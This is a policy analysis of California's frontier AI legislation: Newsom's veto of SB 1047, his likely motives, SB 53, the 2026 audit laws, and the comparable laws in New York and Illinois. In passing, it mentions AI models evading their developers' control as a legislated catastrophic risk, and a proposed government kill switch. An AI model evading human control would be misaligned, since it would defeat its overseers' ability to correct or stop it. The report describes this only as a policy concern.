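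Regulating AI by its uses might also have been harder on small businesses. Dean Ball, a policy writer who took at least some of Newsom's message at face value, warned against this approach on practical grounds. He pointed to a Newsom order that required would-be state contractors to document all their uses of generative AI. SB 1047 would have imposed no developer's duties on a start-up that rented access to someone else's model, but a law on uses could have imposed many duties on it.

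### What evidence was missing?

Newsom did not define the "empirical trajectory analysis" he wanted. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), released the same day, announced that experts would study frontier models, their capabilities and their risks. He probably meant measuring how quickly models were gaining dangerous abilities and then deciding which rules they needed. This approach is consistent with acting before a catastrophe, because the state could respond to a worrying trend before anyone was hurt.

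But Newsom did not say what result would have been enough. He mentioned guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute and his own agencies' studies of threats to infrastructure, both unfinished. There is always more data to collect on a technology that changes every few months, so a governor could use this objection against any bill on future risks.

SB 1047 would have produced some of the missing evidence through its tests, incident reports and audits. Newsom could have wanted that information and still disliked the bill's penalties, but he had to accept or reject the whole bill.

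Newsom's staff could have asked for changes earlier, but Wiener said the governor's office did not engage with his own office while the bill was going through the legislature, according to KQED's *California Blinks*. The day before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom vetoed a bill requiring human operators in heavy driverless trucks. He wrote that he had offered amendments to that bill which the other side did not accept, but he made no similar claim about SB 1047.

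Wiener called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill had no empirical basis, because leading AI researchers had helped to write it. This was a weak reply, since other leading researchers opposed the bill and an expert's support is not empirical evidence. He had a better complaint about timing, since Newsom could have told him in the spring if he thought the bill covered too few models.

### What Newsom said before the veto

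When reporters asked Newsom about the bill in May, he said legislators had to respond to calls for regulation without overdoing it, according to KQED. He gave a fuller answer on 17 September at Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's conference in San Francisco. Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive and the godfather of Newsom's oldest child, interviewed him.

Newsom said he wanted to support "risk taking, but not recklessness", and worried about the bill's "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", according to TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024). He distinguished demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones and said, "I can't solve for everything". Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024) reported that he had 38 AI bills on his desk and described some of the others as "more surgical".

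He also said of California's position in AI, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." But he suggested that people had exaggerated how much SB 1047 would disrupt the industry overnight, and he was more worried about the effect of several bad laws over a few years.

Many opponents feared the bill would harm open models, which was a coherent reason to oppose it, but Newsom did not mention open models in his veto message. He may have decided that the August amendments had fixed the problem, or wanted a reason that sounded less like the industry's. It is unclear from the message and his interviews whether either explanation is right.

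At the time, Newsom said he was undecided. He told the Los Angeles Times that he had watched two AI leaders argue about the bill backstage at Dreamforce. He called it the kind of bill where the decision "depends on who the last person on the call was", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*. He may have been joking, but this was the closest he came to saying that lobbying could influence him.

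### The AI bills he signed

Newsom's office said he had signed 17 bills on generative AI in the 30 days before the veto, though its announcement lists 18.

| Subject | Bills | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images | AB 1831, SB 926, SB 981, SB 1381 | Restrict AI-made child pornography and fake sexual images of real people |
| Elections | AB 2355, AB 2655, AB 2839 | Require labels on AI-altered political advertisements and restrict deceptive election content |
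| Performers | AB 1836, AB 2602 | Limit digital copies of living and dead performers |
| Health care | AB 3030, SB 1120 | Tell patients when AI writes to them about their care, and limit insurers' use of AI |
| Transparency | AB 2013, SB 942 | Make developers describe their training data and help people identify AI-made content |
| Education | AB 2876, SB 1288 | Promote AI literacy and study the use of AI in schools |
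| Privacy and definitions | AB 1008, AB 2885 | Extend privacy law to data stored in AI systems, and define AI in state law |
| State government | SB 896 | Analyse threats to infrastructure and disclose the state's own use of AI |

He signed five of these bills on the day of his Dreamforce interview, some on stage, which he admitted was a bit of a "stunt", according to Government Technology's *California Governor Signs AI Bill Around Election Misinformation*.

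Nearly all of the AI bills Newsom signed deal with present harms, which supports the explanation that Democrats divided over catastrophic and present harms. The exception is SB 896, which requires the state's emergency office to study AI threats to critical infrastructure, including those that could cause mass casualties. So Newsom took catastrophic risk seriously enough to have it studied, but the law gave that work to the state rather than to AI companies.

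Newsom also vetoed some bills on present harms. He vetoed AB 3048, the browser privacy bill, and the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog complained that his own privacy agency had co-sponsored it. He vetoed the driverless truck bill despite support from the Teamsters, a union whose members feared for their jobs. Both bills would have imposed ongoing duties on technology companies.

But AB 2013 also put duties on developers, including small companies and those that publish open models. Newsom's worry about burdening such developers therefore had limits, at least if they only had to publish information.

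### Who lobbied the governor

Newsom heard from many people on both sides. OpenAI, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, technology trade groups and several congressional Democrats urged him to veto the bill. Meta held events to rally start-ups in San Francisco against it, according to the National Organization for Women's *In Dreamforce ‘stunt,’ Newsom signs AI bills to rein in election misinformation*. Chamber of Progress released an AI-generated rock song asking him to "veto the chains that hold us down".

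On the other side, more than 125 people from the entertainment industry asked Newsom to sign the bill, including the actor Pedro Pascal and the producer Shonda Rhimes. They wrote that they wanted a leader who would stand up for everyone, "not just for a few Silicon Valley giants". Wiener held a press conference with the National Organization for Women, youth groups and doctors.

Industry seems to have had better access to Newsom. Opponents hired leading lobbying firms, some of whose principals had ties to him, according to *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece by a critic of the veto, identifies one of these principals as Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant whom Andreessen Horowitz hired.

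The accounts of Ron Conway's role are less solid. Transformer says he "reportedly" lobbied hard against the bill. Astral Codex Ten says much the same, but relies on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters. Neither describes a conversation between Conway and Newsom.

The spending figures do not show how much companies spent lobbying either legislators or Newsom on SB 1047. Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in the first half of 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), but that covered dozens of policies. Google then reported more than $10.7 million for the third quarter, the largest quarterly total in a decade. CalMatters found that nearly $10 million of this went to two associations that ran advertising campaigns. LAist reported that Google's filing lists the governor's office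 among those it lobbied and includes more than 30 bills.

### Reactions to the veto

Google thanked Newsom for helping California lead in responsible AI. OpenAI offered to work with him on deepfakes, child safety and AI literacy, which SB 1047 did not address. Jennifer Barrera, who ran the California Chamber of Commerce, said the bill would have threatened the state's place as a global centre of innovation. She wanted new rules to conform to national standards, but promised to work with the state on the safety of frontier models (CalChamber).

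Lofgren agreed with Newsom about the need for empirical data. She also repeated that the federal government should handle the issue, although he had just written that California might have to act alone.

Anthropic took a middle position again. Jack Clark, a co-founder, called the final bill imperfect but "a promising first step". He welcomed Newsom's support for safety policies and said the company would look for a consensus the following year.

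The sponsors were angrier. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto a gamble with the public's safety. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice said young people would have to live with the harm AI caused. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the "enduring power and influence" of a rich industry (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action). Most of the industry certainly wanted the veto, but Newsom could have reached the same decision on the merits.

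Wiener mocked Newsom for concluding in his veto message that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". The two criticisms are compatible, because a law can be too strict with some companies and miss others. Wiener's stronger argument was that companies' voluntary safety promises were not enforceable. As Kohler and Klaus noted, the veto left only tort law, which mostly works after a disaster.

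### Which motives have evidence behind them?

Concern about **the state's economy** is the motive with the best direct evidence. Newsom spoke repeatedly about keeping California's lead in AI and opened his veto message with it. He had made a similar argument against restricting driverless trucks, so he did not invent the argument for this bill.

The evidence that **tax revenue** influenced Newsom is less direct, because it comes from outside observers. The motive is plausible for any California governor, since the state depends heavily on taxes from wealthy residents, whose incomes rise and fall with technology companies. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, thought this made Newsom unlikely to sign a bill the industry opposed. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress said the governor knew that the sector helped pay for the state's social programmes.

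Concern for the economy does not show that the bill would have done much damage. Mowshowitz looked for signs of damage in share prices. The bill's chances on the prediction market Polymarket fell from 46% to 20% on the day of Newsom's Dreamforce remarks, but he found no substantial movement in AI companies' shares that day or after the veto. Investors apparently thought the bill mattered little to these companies. Share prices are weaker evidence about California's economy, since Nvidia can sell its chips to developers anywhere.

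There is also direct evidence that Newsom vetoed the bill on **policy grounds**. He said he preferred narrower bills aimed at demonstrable risks, and he signed many of them. His claim about small models is the least convincing part of his reasoning, and a year later he signed SB 53, another law aimed at the largest models. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, suggested a simpler reason. He said few people in Sacramento could predict the bill's effects, and a veto may have seemed safer with so many people in the industry calling the bill dangerous.

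Newsom had contact and long friendships with people in the technology industry, but the evidence does not show whether **pressure from industry** affected his decision. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors, including Conway, had each given over $100,000 to his campaign against his recall. But in the year of the veto, he also signed SB 976, which limits "addictive feeds" for children, over the opposition of the technology trade groups Chamber of Progress and NetChoice. His spokesman, Bob Salladay, said Newsom rejected the idea that he had to be the industry's friend or its enemy.

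Congressional Democrats may have made the veto easier. Pelosi was close to Newsom and praised him less than an hour after he announced it. His demand for empirical evidence also resembles what Lofgren and Eshoo wrote in August. He could have gotten the idea from them or from Fei-Fei Li, who interviewed him on stage that year before she opposed the bill. But he rejected the representatives' argument for leaving the subject to Washington.

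There is no direct evidence that **national ambition** was decisive. Catie Stewart, a consultant who used to work for Wiener, said that someone considering a presidential run would be afraid of angering technology donors. Her view of the incentives is reasonable, though she has ties to the losing side. But in September 2024 Kamala Harris was the Democratic nominee, and if she had won, that would probably have kept Newsom out of the next presidential race.

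Voters gave him little reason to veto the bill. The AI Policy Institute polled Californians again, this time with a question it had written with Ball that gave arguments from both sides in random order. It found 62% in favour and 25% against, with support from 68% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. Most voters probably didn't care much about the bill, but they might have cared a great deal after a disaster that it could have prevented. An ambitious governor therefore had reasons both to sign it and to veto it, and no account of his decision includes a private remark or a donor's request that shows which mattered more to him.

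## What did Newsom sign afterwards, and who changed position?

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, another bill by Wiener about catastrophic risks from frontier models. It makes large developers publish how they manage these risks and report serious incidents. Unlike SB 1047, it does not require them to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe. In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, two laws about who may audit AI systems.

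Some people and companies that had opposed SB 1047 supported the later laws. That could mean they had changed their minds, or only that the later laws required less.

### The experts Newsom appointed

After the veto, Newsom set up the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, led it with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. They published their final report in June 2025 and did not endorse any particular bill.

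SB 53's supporters quoted the report at length in a letter to legislators, which appears in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). According to the letter, the experts wanted companies to disclose their models' risks, what they did about them and how they justified their safety decisions. They also wanted to see the results of pre-release tests by companies and outsiders, but warned that people might mistake published results for a guarantee of safety.

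The experts recommended requiring companies to report harmful incidents and allowing users to report them too. They noted that a company can do something dangerous that breaks its own policies but no law, so they suggested whistleblower protections that cover more than illegal conduct. They also thought the state should be able to change both the number in any regulatory threshold and what the threshold measures.

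They wrote that some risks had "unclear but growing evidence", and named AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. They took the dangers more seriously than Lofgren had in 2024, but did not claim that they were proven. This uncertainty is a good argument for starting with disclosure, because a law that collects evidence is useful even to people who doubt the danger. The argument is weaker if a catastrophe could happen before the evidence becomes clear.

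The letter's signers chose passages that supported their bill, so their quotations show what SB 53 borrowed from the report more reliably than they show the report's overall balance.

In March 2025, SB 53 still contained only whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute, and the committee that heard it had received no letters of opposition, according to CalMatters' *SB 53*. Wiener added the rules on safety protocols and incidents in July, after the experts issued their report (MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*).

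### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, the same figure as in SB 1047. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, counts any fine-tuning by the developer towards this total and sets no minimum training cost. Most duties apply only to "large frontier developers", companies that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

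A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework has to describe:

- how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and what safeguards it then applies;
- how it uses outside evaluators;
- how it protects unreleased model weights from theft;
- how it responds to incidents;
- how it manages risks from models it uses internally.

When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

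The law largely lets each company decide what its framework contains. A company must describe its approach to outside evaluation, for example, but it doesn't have to hire an evaluator. But the attorney general can enforce commitments once the company publishes them. A company that commits not to release a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen breaks the law if it releases one, while a commitment only to weigh risks and benefits is much harder to violate. A company may weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

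Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and intended uses. They must also report critical safety incidents and not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. But the attorney general can seek the act's civil penalties only against large developers.

The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

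The law Newsom signed gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. But the law defines an incident narrowly, so a developer would not have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody had yet been hurt. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, when there might still have been time to prevent the harm.

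The act's whistleblower protections cover employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove it would have punished them even without the report. An engineer with no safety role isn't covered, but can still rely on California's general whistleblower law when reporting a violation.

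### What survived from SB 1047

| | SB 1047, final version | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, plus costly fine-tunes | Over 10^26 operations |
| Companies with the main duties | Any developer of a covered model | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Published safety protocol | Yes | Yes |
| Reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Yes | No |
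| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | Yes | Only if the company's own framework contains one |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent |
| Special whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on safety risks |
| Identity checks on large computing customers | Yes | No |
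| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computing, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| CalCompute | A plan for it, if funded | A plan for it, if funded |

In SB 53, Wiener kept the parts of SB 1047 that helped outsiders see what companies were doing, and dropped most of the rules for how companies had to act. An earlier version of SB 53 included an important check on the companies, a requirement for independent audits from 2030, but the legislature passed the bill without it.

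SB 53's penalties are much smaller than SB 1047's. Under SB 1047, a company that spent $250 million on training could have owed $25 million for a first violation that led to deaths. Under SB 53 it would owe at most $1 million, or 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to all of the act's duties. Victims could still sue under ordinary tort law, because SB 53 leaves existing duties in place.

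SB 53 is broader in one respect. It covers a company that used 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train a model at a cost of $80 million. SB 1047 would not have covered that company because the training cost too little.

SB 53 is close to what Anthropic had asked for in July 2024. It has the 15-day reporting period that Anthropic wanted, protects only employees and drops the identity checks on computing customers. Before a catastrophe, the state can punish a company for having no framework, ignoring the one it has or lying about it, but not for choosing weak safeguards. The law is weaker than Anthropic's proposal on liability. Anthropic wanted a company with a poor protocol to share liability if a catastrophe followed, and SB 53 adds no such liability.

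### Does the computing threshold fit the veto?

Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that it covered only the largest models and might give people a false sense of security about smaller ones. SB 53 has the same gap. A specialised biology model that took 10^24 operations to train would fall outside both bills, however dangerous it was. SB 53's revenue test adds another gap, since a small company with a very powerful model has few duties.

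The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". This is a reasonable answer to Newsom's objection, but he could have accepted the same answer in 2024.

Newsom had also wanted rules that kept pace with the technology, but the law he signed, SB 53, is harder to update than the vetoed SB 1047. A state agency would have revised SB 1047's computing thresholds every year. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology will review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

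His other objections are more consistent with his signing SB 53, which imposes no strict technical standards on a model's basic functions and followed a report by experts he had chosen. The duties and penalties in SB 1047, or the way Wiener had developed them, probably mattered more to Newsom than the threshold did. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) called the new law's rules "commonsense guardrails" that would also allow innovation to continue.

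### Democrats stopped voting no

| Vote on SB 53 in 2025 | Ayes–noes | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Senate, 28 May | 37–0 | 27 aye, 3 not voting | 10 aye |
| Full Assembly, 12 September | 59–7 | 55 aye, 5 not voting | 4 aye, 7 no, 9 not voting |
| Full Senate, 13 September | 29–8 | 30 seats, at most 29 aye | 10 seats, at most 8 no |

No Democrat in the Assembly voted against SB 53, according to the Assembly's official record. Three of the Democrats who had voted against SB 1047 were still members. Jacqui Irwin and Cottie Petrie-Norris voted for SB 53. Jasmeet Bains did not vote on it, but she voted on the bills immediately before and after it, so she was probably withholding her support.

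Irwin and Petrie-Norris had voted against SB 1047 a year earlier, so they must have found something about SB 53 or its circumstances more acceptable. Pelosi, Lofgren and the other members of Congress had no vote on SB 53, so there is no similar evidence of whether their views changed.

The late votes also differed from those on SB 1047. Senate staff recorded the Assembly result that night as 45–7, but the official record shows 59–7, so 14 members seem to have added ayes later, and none added a no. On SB 1047, the 14 late votes split evenly between ayes and noes.

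Every Assembly Democrat who voted on SB 53 voted aye, compared with four of the 11 Republicans who voted, a difference of 64 percentage points. Including members who did not vote, the difference was 72 points. For SB 1047, the difference was at most 89 points among those who voted and at most 77 among all members. Of the three Republicans who had withheld their votes on SB 1047 in committee, Diane Dixon supported SB 53, Josh Hoover opposed it, and Joe Patterson again did not vote.

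The Senate's unanimous vote on SB 53 in May is weak evidence of support for the final bill, because Wiener had not yet added the main duties on AI companies. When the Senate voted on the full bill in September, eight senators voted no, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. At least five of them had voted aye in May, since only three senators had not. Some accounts give 29–8 as the Assembly's result, but a bill needs 41 ayes to pass there.

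The second Senate vote divided largely by party if all eight noes came from Republicans, but the totals alone don't show who cast them. They do show that some senators who were willing to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster did not want even light state regulation of AI companies' safety practices.

### The business lobby kept opposing

The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed SB 53, as they had opposed SB 1047. So did the Computer & Communications Industry Association, the Business Software Alliance, the Consumer Technology Association and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group.

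Chamber of Progress also urged legislators to reject the bill. It objected to a $100 million computing threshold, which the final text did not contain, and to the burden of safety protocols on start-ups, though only those with revenue above $500 million would have to write one. Its better point was that the law gives no technical test for evading human control. That vagueness would have been a serious problem in a law that punished companies for failing to prevent such an event, but it matters less in SB 53, which mostly requires a company to explain its own approach and follow it.

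Chamber of Progress also feared that reports would reveal a model's weaknesses to criminals and rivals. The act lets companies remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity or the public. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it.

SB 53's supporters included the California Democratic Party, the California Federation of Labor Unions, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and the University of California. The university's support is notable because Li and other opponents of SB 1047 had warned that the earlier bill would harm academic research. SB 53 would help researchers if the state ever built CalCompute, and it gave developers of open models no new liability for what other people did with them.

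Anthropic endorsed SB 53 but is missing from the Senate's list of supporters. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz are on neither that list nor the list of opponents, but given Anthropic's omission, this does not prove that they were neutral. The large trade associations' opposition to both bills is well documented, and suggests that removing SB 1047's duty of care, audits and heavy penalties did not satisfy them.

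### Enforcement since January 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Only the attorney general can sue for its civil penalties. His department said it could not do this work without extra money, and estimated that it would need eight staff and about $2 million a year.

The public will learn little about enforcement before 2027 unless the attorney general goes to court. Incident reports, companies' summaries of internal risks and whistleblowers' reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly figures on incidents, without naming the companies, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. The CalCompute plan and the Department of Technology's first review of the thresholds are due by the same date.

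The frameworks are easier to check, because large developers must post them online. Outsiders can compare a company's commitments with its public behaviour. But without a whistleblower, an investigation or an audit, they can't tell whether the company followed its internal procedures.

### Audits returned in 2026, but as an option

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Jerry McNerney, a Democratic senator, wrote SB 813, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had voted for SB 1047, wrote AB 1405. Bauer-Kahan said the state could not expect industry "to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

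AB 1405 regulates anyone who checks whether an AI system's internal controls comply with state law. From 2029, these auditors must register with the Government Operations Agency. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that they may not review their own earlier work or have a financial interest that would impair their judgement. They also may not assign an audit to anyone who was responsible for its subject at the company within the past 12 months. They must keep their reports for at least ten years.

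SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier, under which the agency will approve "independent verification organisations" that have the expertise and methods to assess AI systems. McNerney said this carried out a main recommendation of Newsom's expert group, according to La Nación's *Oficial y confirmado*.

Under both laws, audits are voluntary, but an audit can help reduce a company's legal liability if its AI causes harm. This gives careful companies a reason to pay for one, but careless companies can decline, and their models may be the ones that most need checking.

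Newsom did accept compulsory audits in SB 1119, which he signed the next day. The bill requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots (Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*). California does not require audits to protect the public from catastrophic misuse of frontier models. This difference fits the explanation that Democrats found it easier to regulate present harms.

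SB 813 had some Republican support early on. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 10–0 in April 2025, with the Republican Suzette Valladares voting in favor. By January 2026 the voting had become more partisan. In the Appropriations Committee, five Democrats voted for the bill and the Republicans Kelly Seyarto and Megan Dahle voted against it (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026)). The full Senate then passed it 31–7, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 813*. Democrats held 30 seats, so at least one Republican must have voted for it. The version the Senate passed would have created a new state commission on AI standards, while the signed law relies on the existing agency.

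KultureGeek's *Californie : deux nouvelles lois sur l'IA renforcent les audits et la sécurité* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the two laws. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that AI's capabilities had entered a new chapter and that AI policy needed to do the same. The companies also had practical reasons to support the laws, since the audits were optional and might protect them in court.

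Anthropic's support for SB 53 was consistent with its earlier view. In 2024, Dario Amodei worried that auditors would have to judge whether a company had taken reasonable care under SB 1047. Auditing compliance with SB 53 is easier because it mainly involves checking whether the company followed its own framework.

### Weaker laws, changed minds or new events?

The simplest explanation for why Irwin, Petrie-Norris and Anthropic changed position is that the legislation became weaker. Before the veto, Anthropic had described the kind of law it wanted, and SB 53 came close to it. Li could also support disclosure while still objecting to SB 1047's effect on research and open models. None of them needed to change their view of catastrophic risk.

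The trade associations did not change position, even though the later legislation was weaker. If they had opposed SB 1047 only because of its duty of care or its penalties, they would probably have accepted a bill without either. The California Chamber of Commerce also led the opposition to SB 947, a 2026 law that stops employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire workers, so its objections to AI regulation clearly went beyond catastrophic risk.

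OpenAI is the best example of an opponent that changed its position. In 2024 it argued that federal agencies should handle the most serious risks from AI, and that a state should not build up its own expertise to oversee them. Two years later, it supported a system in which California approves the experts who assess AI companies. Lehane attributed the need for new policy to the growth in AI's capabilities. But SB 813 was much less burdensome for OpenAI than SB 1047 would have been, so its support does not show that it would now accept compulsory tests or audits.

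Newsom signed a milder bill in 2025, which fits the first explanation, but his actions in September 2026 are harder to explain that way. When he signed the audit laws, he said recent incidents had strengthened the case for safeguards. Nine days later he issued an executive order that moved some of the laws' deadlines up by about a year and asked experts how to strengthen California's AI safety rules. According to Mondaq, the order raised the possibility of placing independent verifiers inside frontier AI companies and developing a "kill switch" that the government could verify. SB 1047 would have required both outside audits and a shutdown capability.

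He also gave the lack of federal rules as a reason. On 30 September he criticised President Trump for failing to pass comprehensive AI regulation and said California had "to do a lot more", according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. His veto message had already accepted that the state might need to act alone. This position was also useful politically, since he was considering a run for president and the midterm elections were weeks away.

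Newsom did not rule out calling a special session on AI. But his term ends in January 2027, so unless he calls one soon, the next governor will probably decide whether the verifiers and the kill switch become law.

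## Did Democrats divide in the same way in New York, Illinois and Congress?

New York's Democrats divided much as California's had. The Democratic legislature passed a bill limiting which models companies could release, and the Democratic governor cut it back to something close to SB 53. Illinois Democrats hardly divided, and they passed the compulsory audits that California had dropped. Democrats in Congress argued mainly about federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Several who had opposed SB 1047 later defended California's right to regulate frontier models.

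### New York's bill

Alex Bores, a Democrat, introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in the New York Assembly in March 2025. Andrew Gounardes, also a Democrat, introduced it in the Senate three weeks later, and the legislature passed it in June.

The version of New York's bill that passed was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It would have barred large developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing, and it set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047's penalties would have been the same for a model that cost $100 million to train, but they rose with the cost of training, so New York's would have been milder for models that cost more.

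Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul for the next six months. She first proposed replacing nearly the whole bill with California's law, SB 53. The legislators resisted, and the two sides settled on a text based on SB 53 that kept some of New York's stricter rules.

| | RAISE Act as passed | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million |
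| State ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Usual time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty for a first violation | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Largest penalty for later violations | $30 million | $1 million | $3 million |

The removal of the ban on release was the biggest loss for the bill's supporters. Under the June text, New York could have punished a company for releasing a model that the company's tests showed could guide a novice through making a pathogen. The state now has to show that the company broke its published framework or some other duty under the amended law. The revenue test also exempts some companies from the main duties. A start-up that spends $250 million training a model but earns $300 million a year would have had those duties under the June text, but does not have them now.

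Besides a shorter reporting deadline, the legislators won a requirement that companies describe their safety measures "in detail", while California requires them to describe only their approach. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee the law, and large developers will pay for it. California's attorney general had to ask for extra money to enforce SB 53.

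OpenAI and Anthropic both supported New York's law. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, so its support fits the simplest explanation of its behaviour in California, that it could accept disclosure requirements but not a duty to prevent harm.

### Hochul could bargain after the bill had passed

Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature would amend it the following month. New York's governors often make such agreements. The agreement was political. The text she signed was stronger than the amended version and would have stayed law if the legislators had broken the agreement, but they kept it. By July 2026 the amended act was one of three state laws with "the same core regulatory template", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

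Newsom could not negotiate changes to SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill reached him after the legislature had finished passing bills for the year, and it would have become law if he had done nothing. In New York, Hochul had until the end of December to act on a bill passed in June, and it would have died if she had done nothing, so legislators had a reason to compromise with her.

Hochul also had SB 53 to copy, while in 2024 no state had a law of this kind. Newsom took a year, through a veto and a new bill, to get roughly what Hochul negotiated in six months. Although he vetoed SB 1047 and she signed New York's bill, both governors accepted a duty to publish safety plans, and neither accepted a ban on releasing dangerous models. They probably differed less in their views of frontier AI than in the procedures and precedents available to them.

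Newsom could still have bargained before SB 1047 passed, but Wiener said the governor's office didn't engage with his office. Procedure therefore doesn't fully excuse the veto.

### Illinois required the audits

Illinois went further on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, 2026). Most of the act follows SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). No other state had required this. Most of the act takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

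*Illinois Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill Requiring Audits of AI Companies* reports that the Illinois House passed the bill 110–0 and the Senate 52–5. Democrats held 78 of the 118 House seats and 40 of the 59 Senate seats, so at least 32 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate voted for it.

The table shows the party difference, in percentage points, on these votes and on the California votes. The Illinois Senate figure is based on the assumption that every Democrat voted aye and all five noes came from Republicans, so the real difference may have been smaller.

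| Vote | Among those who voted | Counting everyone |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California Assembly, 2024 | at most 89 | at most 77 |
| SB 53, California Assembly, 2025 | 64 | 72 |
| SB 315, Illinois Senate, 2026 | at most 29 | at most 37 |
| SB 315, Illinois House, 2026 | 0 | at most 20 |

Party therefore explains very little in Illinois, although the bill contained a duty that California's Democrats had been unwilling to pass a year earlier.

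Republicans had objections, but they used them to change the bill. John Curran, who led the Senate's Republicans, complained in committee that nothing in it would stop his next-door neighbour from working as an auditor (CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*). His complaint was reasonable, because an audit by an unqualified person might give the public false confidence. The sponsors then amended the bill after talks with Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency, Anthropic and a group called Secure AI. The amended bill specified who could carry out an audit, what it had to cover and how auditors must protect companies' secrets. The Republicans on California's committees in 2024 had simply withheld their votes.

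TechNet, the trade association that had opposed both SB 1047 and SB 53, still objected. Its representative, Ninia Linero, said auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to the Daily Herald, a suburban Chicago newspaper. In 2024 Lofgren had made a similar argument about safety tests, but it is weaker against these audits. If a company promises to test every model for its ability to help with biological weapons, an auditor doesn't need a settled science of AI risk to check whether it ran the tests. The auditor has more room for opinion when the promise is vague.

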